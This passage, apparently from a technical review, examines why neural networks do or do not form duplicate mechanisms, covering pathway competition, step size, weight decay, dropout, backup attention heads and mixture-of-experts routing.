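In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) changed the head start directly by temporarily preventing one pathway from learning. Their network had two pathways of depth 4 and 100 units per layer. When they blocked one pathway for the first 150 epochs, the other learned every pattern. A block in the middle of training affected only the patterns not yet learned, and a block from epoch 750 to 900 changed almost nothing. In simulations of the growth equations, a short early block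 of fixed length had a greater effect at greater depth.

In the run with the late block, the two pathways ended up with equal shares of every pattern, even at depth 4, where Shi and colleagues found uneven shares. The pathways in the later experiment probably started closer together, in which case depth alone would be a poor predictor of winner-takes-all outcomes.

Kleinman and colleagues also permanently removed one pattern from the unblocked pathway. The other pathway, blocked for the first 200 epochs, then learned only that pattern, because the error on it had never gone away. At least in this model, a pathway that loses a competition can therefore still learn, but it gets no gradient once the error has gone.

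### Unbalanced layers can decide the outcome at depth 2

The result that depth 2 is neutral assumes that a unit's incoming and outgoing weights have the same size. Suppose instead that a unit has an incoming weight w and an outgoing weight a, with strength s = a·w. Training with very small steps conserves λ = a² − w², and the growth law becomes

ds/dt = √(λ² + 4s²) · e

With λ = 0 this is the balanced law for L = 2. Two units can both start with a strength of 0.001, and so contribute equally to the output, but grow at very different rates. If one has weights a = 1 and w = 0.001 and the other has 0.0316 for both, the first initially grows about 500 times as fast. With a target of 1, it ends up with 99.6 per cent of the strength.

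Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, analyse this case in a network with two hidden units. If the faster unit finishes learning before the slower one would begin, the network specialises, meaning that one unit carries the whole pattern. This becomes more likely as the faster unit becomes more unbalanced relative to the slower one. They consider only outgoing weights that are larger than the incoming ones. Wang's results on the ratio of outgoing to incoming weights in ReLU networks fit this account.

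Earlier work had attributed specialisation to the activation function, because sigmoidal networks specialised and ReLU networks did not. By choosing the starting weights, Jarvis and colleagues produced a ReLU network that specialised and a sigmoidal one that didn't. A report of duplicates in one type of network is therefore hard to generalise without knowing how its weights were initialised.

### Why shared structure learns fastest

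The pathways discussed so far all connect the same inputs to the same outputs. When a network learns several tasks, training may also produce either one shared mechanism or a separate one for each task. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) study this in *The Neural Race Reduction* using gated deep linear networks. The layers of these networks are linear, but switches turn parts of the network on or off for each example, so the whole network can compute a nonlinear function.

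In their main task, the network receives its input through one of M input domains (separate banks of units) and has to produce its output in one of M output domains. The required map is the same for all M² input-output pairs. The network could use a dedicated pathway for each pair or send every pair through one shared hidden layer, and both designs can fit the training data perfectly.

The shared design learns faster because the gradient on a weight is a sum over all the routes that use it. With ten input and ten output domains, a hidden layer can serve anything from one route to all 100. Saxe and colleagues find that, if P routes share the hidden layer, it grows at a rate proportional to P, and the layers before and after it grow at a rate proportional to √P. With full sharing, the hidden layer therefore grows 100 times as fast as in a dedicated pathway, and the layers before and after it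 grow 10 times as fast. If a network contains both designs, the shared one reduces the error before the dedicated ones have grown much, and the dedicated ones stop learning.

This advantage depends on how many routes training covers. When it covered only a few, separate pathways were not much slower and the shared structure did not dominate. The shared structure dominated reliably once training covered about 40 per cent of the routes, and the network then also performed well on routes it had never seen. Tests on transformed versions of two image datasets, with 1,600 and 10,000 possible tasks, gave roughly the same threshold.

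The starting weights also had to be small. With large ones, the network fitted the trained routes just as well, but it kept different random representations for different input domains and failed on the untrained routes. Large starting weights can thus leave a network with many separate solutions to the same problem.

The race removes separate mechanisms for the same computation when one mechanism could serve all the tasks. It does not favour either of two copies of the fully shared mechanism, because both serve the same number of routes and learn at the same speed. Their relative strengths depend on depth and starting weights, as in the simple chains.

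### Large steps move strength back to the weaker pathways

The growth laws assume infinitesimally small steps. With steps of finite size, gradient descent is stable near a minimum only if the sharpness is below 2/η, where η is the step size. On a bowl with curvature λ, one step multiplies the distance from the bottom by |1 − ηλ|, so the distance grows when ηλ is above 2.

Kim and Lee calculate how the sharpness depends on the way the pathways share a pattern. Changing any one weight in a pathway of strength s changes the output at the rate s^(1−1/L). At zero error, the sharpness is the sum of the squares of these rates over all the weights:

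sharpness = L Σ s^(2−2/L)

At L = 2 this is twice the total strength, however the pathways divide it. For deeper pathways the exponent exceeds 1, so a single strong pathway is sharper than several weak ones. With a target strength σ, a single pathway gives a sharpness of L σ^(2−2/L), and H equal pathways multiply this by

H^(2/L−1)

For two pathways, the factor is 0.79 at depth L = 3, 0.71 at L = 4 and 0.57 at L = 10. As L grows, it approaches 1/H, where H is the number of pathways.

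A step size can therefore make the single-pathway solution unstable while an even split remains stable. In the ten-layer example with a target of 1, a single pathway has a sharpness of 10 and is unstable for steps above 0.2, while an even split has a sharpness of 5.74 and is stable for steps up to about 0.35.

Training with a step size in this window has two phases. At first the strengths are small, so the sharpness is low and the head start grows as it does with tiny steps. As the dominant pathway approaches the target, the sharpness rises past 2/η and the error begins to alternate in sign, a regime known as the edge of stability. The oscillation then moves strength from the dominant pathway to the others, and the sharpness falls.

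Two steps at L = 4 show why. Each step adds η·e·w³ to a weight w. Suppose η·e is −0.1 in the first step and +0.1 in the second. A weight of 1 falls to 0.9 and recovers only to 0.973, because the second step starts from a smaller weight. A weight of 0.5 falls to 0.4875 and recovers to 0.499. The strong pathway loses 2.7 per cent of its weight and the weak one 0.2 per cent. The output is now slightly low on average, so training pushes both pathways up slightly on average. This push is also larger for the strong pathway, but by a smaller ratio than the shrinkage, so the net effect is a transfer from the strong pathway to the weak one.

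The transfer stops once the sharpness falls to 2/η, where η is the step size, so the final split depends on the step size. With ten layers and a step size of 0.25, the formula gives a final split of roughly 87 to 13. Full balance requires a step size near the top of the window. Kim and Lee observed this pattern in two-pathway networks of depth 20. Small steps left one dominant pathway, larger steps gave more balanced splits, and the sharpness settled at 2/η.

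Patterns with a large target strength spread across pathways first, because they have the highest sharpness. Suppose two four-layer pathways must learn one pattern of strength 4 and another of strength 1. If each pattern is concentrated in one pathway, the strong one has a sharpness of 32 and the weak one a sharpness of 4. At a step size of 0.08, the strong pattern spreads and the weak one stays in a single pathway. A network can therefore contain duplicates of its strongest patterns and single copies of the rest.

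The step size also cannot be too large, or the dominant pathway overshoots so far that its weights cross zero and the analysis no longer applies. Kim and Lee calculate that the largest step from which a single pathway is certain to recover is 1.8 times the usual stability limit at depth 3 and 2.9 times at depth 20. At depth 20, fully balancing two pathways takes a step 1.9 times the usual limit, but balancing eight takes one 6.5 times the limit, far beyond the guaranteed range. Kim and Lee suggest this may be one reason learning-rate warm-up helps, since small early steps get the network through its sharpest period and larger steps can then spread strength across pathways.

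Kim and Lee prove the transfer only near the balanced solution, and they assume, based on existing theory, that the sharpness stays close to 2/η. They do not prove that every network with a dominant pathway gets near that solution, but their experiments support this wider claim. In one experiment, on a two-pathway tanh network of depth 3, one pathway dominated when the step size was small, and the two ended nearly equal when it was large. Tanh networks usually needed a slightly larger step size than linear ones to balance fully.

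#### Pathways of unequal depth

If pathways have different depths, one can get a head start even if they all start at the same strength. When both have a strength of 0.001, a three-layer pathway grows about six times as fast as a seven-layer one, so small-step training favours the shallow pathway. The sharpness becomes Σ Lₕ sₕ^(2−2/Lₕ), where Lₕ and sₕ are the depth and strength of pathway h, and an even split no longer minimises it. For depths of 3 and 7 and a target of 1, the flattest solution gives the shallow pathway about 81 per cent of the total strength.

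Kim and Lee trained such pairs, with depths of 3, 5 and 7, from equal starting strengths, using the largest step size that still allows the flattest solution. The strengths converged to the predicted split. Large steps thus kept the deeper pathway in use, though it ended up weaker than the shallower one.

They state that concentrating a pattern in a shallow pathway gives a sharper minimum than concentrating it in a deep one, but for a target of 1 their formula gives the opposite, with a sharpness of 3 for the three-layer pathway and 7 for the seven-layer one. The claim is true for this pair only when the target strength is below about 0.11. The prediction that the pathways will share the pattern still holds, because the 81/19 split has a sharpness of 2.67, lower than either pathway alone. But that is only 11 per cent below the sharpness of the three-layer pathway, a much smaller reduction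 than for two pathways of equal depth, so the range of suitable step sizes is also narrower.

### Weight decay favours a single pathway

Weight decay also affects how strength is divided among the pathways. We derived the calculations below for weight decay, dropout and noise from the pathway model ourselves, and no experiment here tests them.

A pathway of strength s has L weights of size s^(1/L), so its squared weights sum to L s^(2/L). Replacing one pathway of strength 1 with k copies of strength 1/k changes the total from L to

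k · L · (1/k)^(2/L) = L k^(1−2/L)

The k copies therefore have a weight-decay penalty k^(1−2/L) times that of a single copy. At L = 2 the factor is 1, so weight decay favours neither one copy nor several. For two copies, the factor is 1.26 at L = 3, 1.41 at L = 4 and 1.74 at L = 10.

The factor for the sum of squared weights is the reciprocal of the sharpness factor. For example, an even split across two four-layer pathways multiplies the sharpness by 0.71 and the sum of squared weights by 1.41. At every depth above 2, large steps therefore favour splitting while weight decay favours a single pathway. Both are neutral at depth 2.

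Suppose weight decay of strength β adds β times each weight to that weight's gradient. When two pathways in a network of L layers contribute equally, the remaining error is just large enough to offset the decay, and a small difference between the pathways grows at a rate of β(L−2). With β = 0.0001, a step size of 0.1 and four layers, the difference doubles about every 35,000 steps. A short training run could therefore end with the copies still nearly equal, even though weight decay would eventually remove one.

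Weight decay acts throughout training, while the transfer caused by large steps stops when the sharpness falls to 2/η. A network subject to both should therefore settle near that boundary, with its strength as concentrated as the step size allows. If the step size then falls during training, as it usually does, the boundary moves towards a single pathway. Whether the pathway strengths move with it depends on how much training remains.

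### Dropout and independent noise favour several units

Suppose dropout disables each unit with probability p and divides the surviving activations by 1 − p, so that the average stays the same. A unit that contributes c to the output then adds a random error with variance c²·p/(1−p). If the units drop out independently, the variances add:

noise variance = p/(1−p) · Σc²

With a dropout rate of p = 0.1, one unit contributing 1 gives a variance of 0.11, and two units contributing 0.5 each give 0.056. In general, splitting a contribution equally among k copies divides the variance by k. This holds even at L = 2, where large steps and weight decay favour neither one pathway nor several.

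Dropout disrupts a deep, narrow pathway more than a shallower or wider one. If a four-layer pathway has one unit in each of its three hidden layers, it stays intact in a given training step with probability 0.73, and its output has a variance of 0.37. Splitting it into two independent pathways halves the variance and lowers the expected loss by about 0.093. With β = 0.0001, the split adds only 0.00008 in weight decay, far less than that reduction.

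Real pathways are wider, and the benefit of a second pathway shrinks quickly with width. If 100 units already share a contribution of 1 equally, the variance at p = 0.1 is about 0.001, and a second pathway can remove only half of that. Dropout favours spreading a contribution over many units, whether or not those units form separate pathways. It also separates exact clones, as Joudaki and colleagues found, so it should produce near-duplicates with different weights.

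Independent noise inside the units has a similar effect. If k units compute the same value, each with an independent random error of variance v, and the output averages them, the error of the average has variance v/k. Two copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 reduce the variance by only 10 per cent.

The result is different for noise in the inputs. If two neighbouring camera pixels have equal brightness and independent sensor noise, two units that each read a different pixel halve the noise variance in the output, and so does a single unit that averages both pixels. When the incoming and outgoing weights are scaled to minimise the sum of their squares, that sum is 2 for the pair of units and 1.41 for the single unit. Weight decay therefore favours merging the two units, even in a network with only one hidden layer. Exact copies that both read the same pixel would not reduce its noise.

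A single unit can also reduce the effect of its internal noise. If that noise has a fixed size, larger incoming weights strengthen the signal relative to it, and smaller outgoing weights keep the output the same. Weight decay limits this because it penalises the imbalance between incoming and outgoing weights. Copies are most useful when noise inside the units is large and the weights cannot grow freely.

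### The forces side by side

The noise from SGD's random batches can also draw units towards being exact copies of each other, an effect that Chen and colleagues describe as stochastic collapse. The table includes it with the other forces.

| Force | Effect on copies | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps from unequal starting strengths | Against: the stronger pathway takes most of the pattern | Depth above 2. At depth 2 the ratio stays fixed |
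| Nearly equal starts, as in very wide layers | For: even sharing persists | Until depth amplifies the remaining differences |
| Unequal incoming and outgoing weights | Against: the most unbalanced unit learns first | Even at depth 2 |
| Shared structure | Against separate mechanisms for the same computation | Small starting weights and enough trained routes |
| Large steps | For: oscillation moves strength to weaker pathways | Depth above 2, until sharpness falls to 2/η |
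| Weight decay | Against: copies need larger total squared weights | Depth above 2, and slowly |
| Dropout | For: independent failures average out | Any depth, mainly in narrow pathways |
| Independent noise inside units | For: errors average out | Any depth, if the errors are nearly uncorrelated |
| Batch noise in SGD | For: it can merge similar units | Large steps and small batches |

### Limits of the linear models

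The depth L counts only the layers of weights that belong to a single pathway. Layers that all the pathways share speed up or slow down every pathway equally, so they don't affect the ratio of the pathways' growth rates. In a network with skip connections, a row of units between two points of the residual stream has just two layers of weights of its own, one reading from the stream and one writing to it. For two such rows, the models predict weak competition at most, however deep the whole network is. The ten-layer result applies only to networks that contain separate ten-layer branches.

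Models with linear pathways also leave out most of the ways two subnetworks can differ. A linear pathway can only carry each pattern more or less strongly, so two pathways that carry a pattern perform the same computation on it. These models therefore have no parallel mechanisms that reach the same answer by different nonlinear computations. They also have no backups, since the pathways don't receive each other's activations.

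The exact results also assume that each layer lines up with the patterns in the data from the start, or soon after. Shi and colleagues argue that a tanh network should behave almost linearly because training should keep its units in the middle of their range, but they call this only a high-level argument. Their ReLU and tanh simulations and Kim and Lee's tanh test give some support. All of these networks were small and trained on simple tasks. Competition in networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) is a separate test.

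*Make Haste Slowly* (2025), by Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, shows that for any ReLU network and task, some gated linear network produces the same output throughout training, although finding a simple one can be difficult. The paper compares two candidate gated networks on a small classification task that either a linear or a nonlinear boundary can solve. A ReLU network with 128 hidden units followed the loss curve of whichever gated network learned faster. It switched to the nonlinear solution while a linear one was still available, at roughly the point where the two gated networks' calculated learning times crossed.

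Speed therefore predicted which of two mechanisms a nonlinear network learned. In a second task, where the network had to report an object's properties in different contexts, the ReLU network reused the same hidden units across contexts, and adding contexts or hidden layers increased this reuse. Each context-specific group of units was active in only two of the three contexts, and the other groups corrected its errors there, so the network needed all the groups to answer correctly. The groups were neither separate modules for each context nor copies of one another.

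## How later layers combine or choose between copies

Later layers have to combine all the activations they receive into a single result, whether training leaves one pathway or several. Most do this by adding, so they don't choose between copies.

### Linear readers add their inputs

If two copies both have activation h, and a unit's weights on them are a₁ and a₂, their joint contribution to the unit's sum is

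a₁h + a₂h = (a₁ + a₂)h

The unit therefore responds only to the total of the two weights, as when a single unit is split into two.

A transformer's output works in nearly the same way. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) split the logit of the correct token into a sum of direct effects, one for each component that writes to the residual stream. The split is exact only if the final normalisation stays fixed. Two heads with direct effects of 2 each add as much to the logit as one head with a direct effect of 4.

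When two copies have equal activations, the later layer's output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, so the split between them depends on how training adjusts those weights. If the copies themselves stay fixed, any initial gap between the two weights shrinks only through weight decay. With a step size of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001, the gap halves about every 69,000 steps.

Copies that differ only in scale contribute unequally to the next layer's output, even though they carry the same information. If their activations are h and 2h, the gradient on the second copy's outgoing weight is twice as large. If both weights start at zero, they reach 0.2 and 0.4 when the combined output is h, so the second copy supplies 80 per cent of it.

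Near-duplicates differ in quality as well as size. Suppose two units estimate the same strong signal with independent errors of variance 1 and 4. The weights that minimise the squared error are close to 0.8 and 0.2. They give an error variance of 0.8, compared with 1 for the better unit alone and 1.25 for an even split. Training therefore gives the more reliable unit more weight but still uses the other.

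Training sets the weights that a later layer gives to the copies, and those weights are the same for every input. If the better copy has a weight of 0.8 and outputs 0 on a photograph where the right value is 1, the later layer outputs about 0.2. To choose between copies for each input, the layer needs weights that depend on the input, or a nonlinearity that changes the effect of the sum.

Even a simple threshold can make both copies indispensable. A unit that computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1) acts as an AND gate, outputting 1 when both copies are at 1 and 0 when either is missing.

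Adding the outputs of parallel branches does not by itself push them to compute the same thing, and branches in image networks often specialize in different features. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) studied networks whose layers split into branches that cannot exchange information until they rejoin. In one layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, all nine units that distinguish black-and-white from colour are in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 units. In the next layer, all 30 curve-related units are in a branch with 96 of the 480 units. The odds of this happening by chance are below one in 10⁸ for the first layer and one in 10²⁰ for the second.

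Voss and colleagues suspect, but do not test, a feedback loop in which the early part of a branch gains most from features that its later part uses, and the later part builds on whatever the early part supplies. We also cannot tell from their counts whether some of the 30 curve-related units are near-duplicates of one another.

### A saturated softmax acts like an OR gate

A language model's last step is a softmax, which turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The loss, in units called nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability. If the right answer has a logit of z and 1,000 alternatives are at 0, the loss is

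ln(1 + 1,000 e^(−z))

The table gives this loss for two copies that each add 10 to z, and for two weaker copies that each add 3.

| Copies working | Loss if each adds 10 | Loss if each adds 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.000002 | 1.25 |
| One | 0.044 | 3.93 |
| None | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Removing one of the strong copies raises the loss by about 0.044 nats, and removing both raises it by about 6.9. The softmax therefore works like an OR gate, since either copy is enough. Removing one of the weak copies raises the loss by 2.7 nats, so neither is enough alone. A copy can be enough alone only if it adds well over 6.9 to the right answer's logit, because at 6.9 the right answer has a probability of one half.

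The OR gate works with duplicate copies, but training through it does little to produce them. The slope of the loss with respect to z is the right answer's probability minus 1. Its size is 0.999 when neither copy has learned anything and 0.043 once one of them adds 10 to z. A copy that learns first therefore reduces the other's gradient by about 96 per cent.

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) had to drop layers at random during training to get a network with two working copies. Their model had two attention layers with one head each. Given a number from 1 to 15 followed by an equals sign, it had to repeat the number. They dropped each layer's contribution with probability 0.4 but always kept at least one, so each layer had to do the task alone about three times in ten. A network with only one working copy would have had to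 guess whenever that copy was dropped, which would have added about 2.7 nats to the loss each time. Training produced a copying mechanism in both layers, and either one was enough to do the task.

They built this model to test a method that explains a network's outputs using as few parts of its weights as possible. The method missed many of the attention parts, as expected, since half of them are enough to reproduce the answer. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that the softmax inside an attention head can saturate in the same way, so this kind of redundancy may not be limited to the output.

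### Normalisation rescales what is left

Before the final softmax, a transformer divides each token's vector by a factor proportional to the vector's length, usually with LayerNorm. This partly makes up for a missing copy without any component changing its behaviour.

Suppose two copies each add 2 along the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the vector is perpendicular to that direction and has length 3. The vector is then (4, 3), which has length 5, so dividing by its length gives the answer a share of 4/5 = 0.80. Removing one copy leaves (2, 3), which has a length of about 3.61, and the share falls to 0.55. If the vector were still divided by 5, the share would fall to 0.40.

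Rushing and Nanda give a general formula for removing a head when no other component responds:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Here S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the removal, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. In the example, S/S′ is 1.39, the logit is 0.80 and ΔDE is −0.40, so the logit falls by 0.245. Rescaling offsets the other 0.155 of the 0.40 lost from the direct effect.

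How much rescaling makes up for a removed copy depends on what else is in the vector. If the part at right angles to the copies has a length of 0.5, removing a copy lowers the share only from 0.99 to 0.97. If it has a length of 30, the share falls by half and rescaling does almost nothing. A small change of scale can still matter in a real model, because it multiplies the whole logit. With a logit of 15, a scale ratio of 1.02 and a head whose direct effect is 0.5, the logit falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5 under the formula.

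Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio by removing one head from Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a million tokens of text. Among the 2 per cent of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect, S/S′ was above 1 in 91 per cent of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, in 99 per cent when they used an average, and in all cases when they used zero. They chose this head because it shows the effect well, so these figures are not for a typical head.

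Rescaling isn't evidence of a duplicate, because it happens whenever the removed output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, even if the remaining components computed something quite different.

### Attention heads can attend elsewhere

An attention head computes its attention strengths from the residual stream, so an earlier head's output can change where a later head attends. The later head can then contribute more or less depending on whether the answer is already in the stream, so the choice between copies happens at run time.

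In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found two ways that later attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, respond to what earlier heads have written. The model had to complete sentences with the correct one of two names, which earlier heads copy to the output. Backup heads also copy names, but they attend less to a name that an earlier head has already written. Negative heads attend more to a name that has already been written, and they lower the logit of whatever they attend to.

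Suppose a backup head divides its attention between the name "John" and a neutral token with a score of 0. Its score for "John" is 3, but falls to −3 if an earlier head has already written "John". After the softmax, "John" gets 95 per cent of the backup head's attention if the earlier head hasn't written the name and 5 per cent if it has. The backup head therefore copies "John" at nearly full strength only when the earlier head fails to.

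Reversing the two scores gives a negative head, which in this example subtracts 2 times its attention from the logit. If the earlier head adds 4, the negative head subtracts 1.9, leaving 2.1. Without the earlier head, the negative head subtracts only 0.1, so the logit falls by 2.2 instead of 4. The negative head has made up 45 per cent of the loss, although it never raises the right answer's logit and is not a copy of any other head.

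McDougall and colleagues examined the weights of one negative head, in the eleventh of the model's twelve layers. In a simplified setting, for 96 per cent of the vocabulary, the head attended most strongly to the token the model was currently predicting. For 85 per cent of the vocabulary, an attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

A second negative head, one layer later, suppresses predictions in the same way. Once the first head has suppressed a prediction, the second has less to suppress, and removing the first often causes the second to suppress the prediction instead. Two heads with the same mechanism can thus be active at different times without a separate component to choose between them.

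The mechanism of the backup heads is less clear. They are controlled by something in the earlier heads' output other than the signal that the model already predicts the name. When McDougall and colleagues removed that signal from the backup heads' input, most of the heads behaved much as before.

### Routers pick among experts

Mixture-of-experts models replace a layer's single large block of units with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (Omi, Sen and Farhadi, 2025) describes the standard design. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get one score per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The layer then adds up the outputs of the top few experts, each multiplied by its weight.

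A router may also choose between exact copies, and its choice then has no effect on the output. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) uses such a layer in a proof, with several identical experts and some distinct specialists. In a small version, three copies and two specialists handle one input each. All three copies are in use, although any one of them could handle all three of their inputs. If an engineer can keep only three experts and chooses those with the largest average output over all five inputs, the three copies are kept and the layer fails on the specialists' inputs. Keeping one copy and both specialists would have covered all five inputs.

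#### Experts that start as copies

Near-identical experts exist mainly because engineers create them. In a method called upcycling, they turn an ordinary trained model into a mixture of experts by copying each block of units several times and adding a randomly initialized router. Unlike identical units in an ordinary layer, the copies can become different during training because the router sends them different tokens.

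However, the experts separate very little. In *DeRS*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined an upcycled model that answers questions about images, with four experts in each converted layer. After training, the experts' weights had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with one another and with the original block, so they differed by less than about 4.5 per cent of their length. In a smaller model of the same kind, the researchers trained one shared block plus a small correction for each expert. This added 1.2 million parameters, compared with 1.24 billion for full-size experts, and the average test score was 57.5, compared with 57.4.

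Other upcycling work tries to make the copies differ. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) resets a fraction of each expert's units to random weights before training. *Router Upcycling* (2025) uses several routers instead of one and reports that this lowers the similarity of the experts' outputs by 2 to 4 per cent in the layers it singles out.

A router can also stop sending tokens to some cloned experts. Sha (2026), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers*, put two clones into each of a video model's 30 layers. With a simple linear router, the clones' similarity stayed above 0.99. With a more complex router, about a third of the layers ended up using only one expert, and a stronger penalty for unbalanced use did not prevent this. Sha also found that low-precision arithmetic rounded many small weight updates to zero, so some of the similarity between clones may come from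 the hardware. The study covers one model and comes from one independent researcher.

#### Experts that start from random weights

Experts with random starting weights look quite different from one another. Omi and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the outputs of all pairs of experts in a layer, for models with 32 experts per layer. In their larger model, the lowest value was 0.024 with the usual penalty for unbalanced use and 0.003 with a new penalty that encourages the router to send similar tokens to the same experts. They argue that the usual penalty spreads similar tokens over many experts, which then learn the same things. Both values are close to zero, so by this measure there was little redundancy to reduce.

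Swapping experts often changes a layer's output very little. In *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied models made by combining specialised ones, for example by averaging, which sends many tokens to different experts. For each change, they compared the dropped experts with their replacements. Even the best-matching pair had an average similarity of only 0.04 to 0.10, but the layer's whole output before and after the change had a similarity of 0.90 to 0.98.

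They call this redundancy at the level of the mixture. Much of the similarity may arise simply because the old and new selections usually share some experts. Suppose three experts have outputs of equal length, all at right angles, and weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Replacing one of the weaker experts with an unrelated one still gives a similarity of 0.40/0.44 = 0.91. Wang and colleagues compared the real changes with random ones that had the same overlap and weights, and the real ones scored higher by 0.11 to 0.15. The random changes must therefore have reached about 0.75 or more, so most of the similarity didn't depend on the specific replacements.

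Two other results fit this account. In *HDA-MoE* (2026), replacing any selected expert except the top one with an unselected expert left an average output similarity of 0.949, while replacing the top expert had a larger effect. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) cites a finding that the output of DeepSeekMoE's top expert alone has a similarity of 0.95 with the sum of all six experts' outputs. Because one expert dominates the sum, replacing another can have little effect even if the two are not copies.

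Removing experts gives a similarly ambiguous result. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports that in the model OLMoE, removing seven of the eight active experts in any tested layer from 0 to 9 raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average. Removing two in layer 15 raised it by 0.155. But removing a single expert moved the token's vector about 41 times as far in layer 15 as in layer 0, so the early experts may be dispensable because they contribute little, rather than because other experts duplicate them.

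In *UniPool*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) replaced the router of one deep layer with random choices in each of three large models, and accuracy fell by only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. They take this as a sign that the layer's experts are only weakly differentiated, but the drop may also be small because a single layer has little effect on the final answer.

Some systems use this tolerance at run time. *BuddyMoE* (2025) describes one that replaces an expert missing from fast memory with a "buddy" expert that behaves similarly on overlapping sets of tokens.

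#### How routers divide the inputs

Experts do not appear to each handle a single subject, such as law or chemistry. For each expert, *RouterInterp* (2026) found the 20 features of a token's vector that best predicted whether the token was assigned to that expert, then grouped those features by meaning. The features of an expert with a single subject would form one group, but they formed 10.8 groups on average in OLMoE and 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

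The division of tokens among experts also depends partly on chance early in training. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) tracked which expert ranked first for each token in a small model with 64 experts per layer. At the start of training, the top expert for a token matched between two snapshots 200 steps apart hardly more often than chance, but in the second half of training it matched for over 90 per cent of tokens. The paper also notes that experts with entirely separate tokens may still learn similar functions.

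*MoE Pretraining* (Xin, 2026) shows that a tiny change to one starting weight can change which experts a model chooses. Xin trained pairs of small language models on the same data, with starting weights that were identical except for one, which differed by the smallest amount the computer can represent. In the first 16 steps, the routing decisions that changed were almost exactly those where the last expert chosen and the first one rejected had nearly equal scores. A changed decision sends the gradient to a different expert, so the two models become more different as training continues. By the end, 93 per cent of routing decisions differed, and the predictions differed 81 per cent as much as they would have with new random starting weights. The loss did not worsen by more than the normal variation between runs.

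Ordinary models without routers were much more stable in the same test, with differences of about 13 per cent of that level. Xin also changed how the work was divided among processors, which alters rounding too. Making this change 10 per cent of the way through training had a large effect on the final model, while making it at 84 per cent had almost none. The router selects experts for every token at run time, but which expert learns which tokens is largely settled early in training.

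When a near-tie switches a token from one exact copy to another, the output at that step stays the same. But only the chosen copy gets the gradient, so the copies start to differ at the next step.

### A late gate between precomputed policies

Ryan Kidd, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that having to choose just before the output could lead a network to build the same machinery twice. His example is an animal that meets a predator and must fight or flee. The right response depends on the predator's strength and speed, which the animal learns only at the last moment. If that leaves no time to plan, the animal should work out the best way to fight and the best way to flee in parallel, then choose between them once it has this information. If each plan requires a process that ranks candidate policies, and perhaps searches through them, the brain may contain two such processes.

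The proposal only works if the deciding variable arrives late, with little time to compute afterwards. The best policies for its different values have to differ so much that most of the work on one is no use for the other. Each policy has to be hard enough to find that it needs planning machinery, and the network has to be unable to learn that machinery once and reuse it. Kidd allows that a model of the world may take too many resources to duplicate, in which case two planners with different goals could share one.

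The last assumption may not hold for transformers, because they apply the same weights to every token. A transformer could in principle run one planner at two token positions, on fighting at one and on fleeing at the other. A network may also not need separate policies. Suppose the value of each action is u + v × w, where v is the late variable and u and w are numbers that the network can compute in advance. The network then needs only u and w for each action to compare the actions once v is known, without having completed either plan.

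To test the proposal, Kidd suggests training a network on a game in which it has to store a summary of the situation in its second-to-last layer. The last layer then receives a random variable that strongly affects the best policy. If the proposal is right, the earlier layers should separate into modules, and the last layer should act as a gate between the stored policies. Kidd suspects that the planning function would then appear more than once.

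The last layer needs a nonlinearity for this to work, because a purely linear layer can only add a fixed amount for v, whatever the stored policies are. If p and q are the two policies' outputs, both between 0 and 1, and v is 0 or 1, then two ReLU units can act as the gate:

max(0, p − v) + max(0, q − (1 − v))

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.9, this gives 0.3 when v = 0 and 0.9 when v = 1.

No one appears to have published results from this test. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues trained context-switching networks that reused hidden units across contexts, but those networks are not a substitute because they received the context before the last layer. Gated linear networks learn shared structure faster, which counts against the proposal wherever sharing is possible, but Kidd's assumptions are meant to rule sharing out.

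Even if a network contained two planners with different goals, a search for near-duplicates would miss them, because they would produce different activations on the same input. They would not be backups or parallel mechanisms either, because neither could supply the other's answer. Disabling the planner for fleeing should hurt performance only when v selects flight. Showing that the planning machinery is duplicated would require comparing how the two planners compute, for example by testing whether one can take over the other's goal when only its inputs and outputs are retrained.

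## Experiments on small networks

Researchers who train a small network on an artificial task know beforehand which computation solves it, so they can count the parts of the network that perform it. In some of these experiments, several units or attention heads ended up doing the same job even though the training wasn't designed to produce copies. In others, a few components came to perform most of the computation, or the researchers set up the training so that copies had to form.

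### Surplus units that share a teacher unit

*Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) reports the clearest case of copies forming unprompted. The researchers trained one network, the student, to imitate a fixed network, the teacher, using data the teacher generated. Both had a single hidden layer, and the teacher's outputs included a little added random noise. Since the researchers knew how many hidden units the teacher had, they knew how many of the student's were surplus.

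In one run the teacher had two hidden units and the student had five, with a sigmoidal (S-shaped) activation function. Training adjusted both incoming and outgoing weights, and no student unit stayed idle. Two student units ended up with nearly the same incoming weights as one teacher unit, and the other three matched the second teacher unit. Each teacher unit had an outgoing weight of 4, and the outgoing weights within each group of student units added up to about 4.

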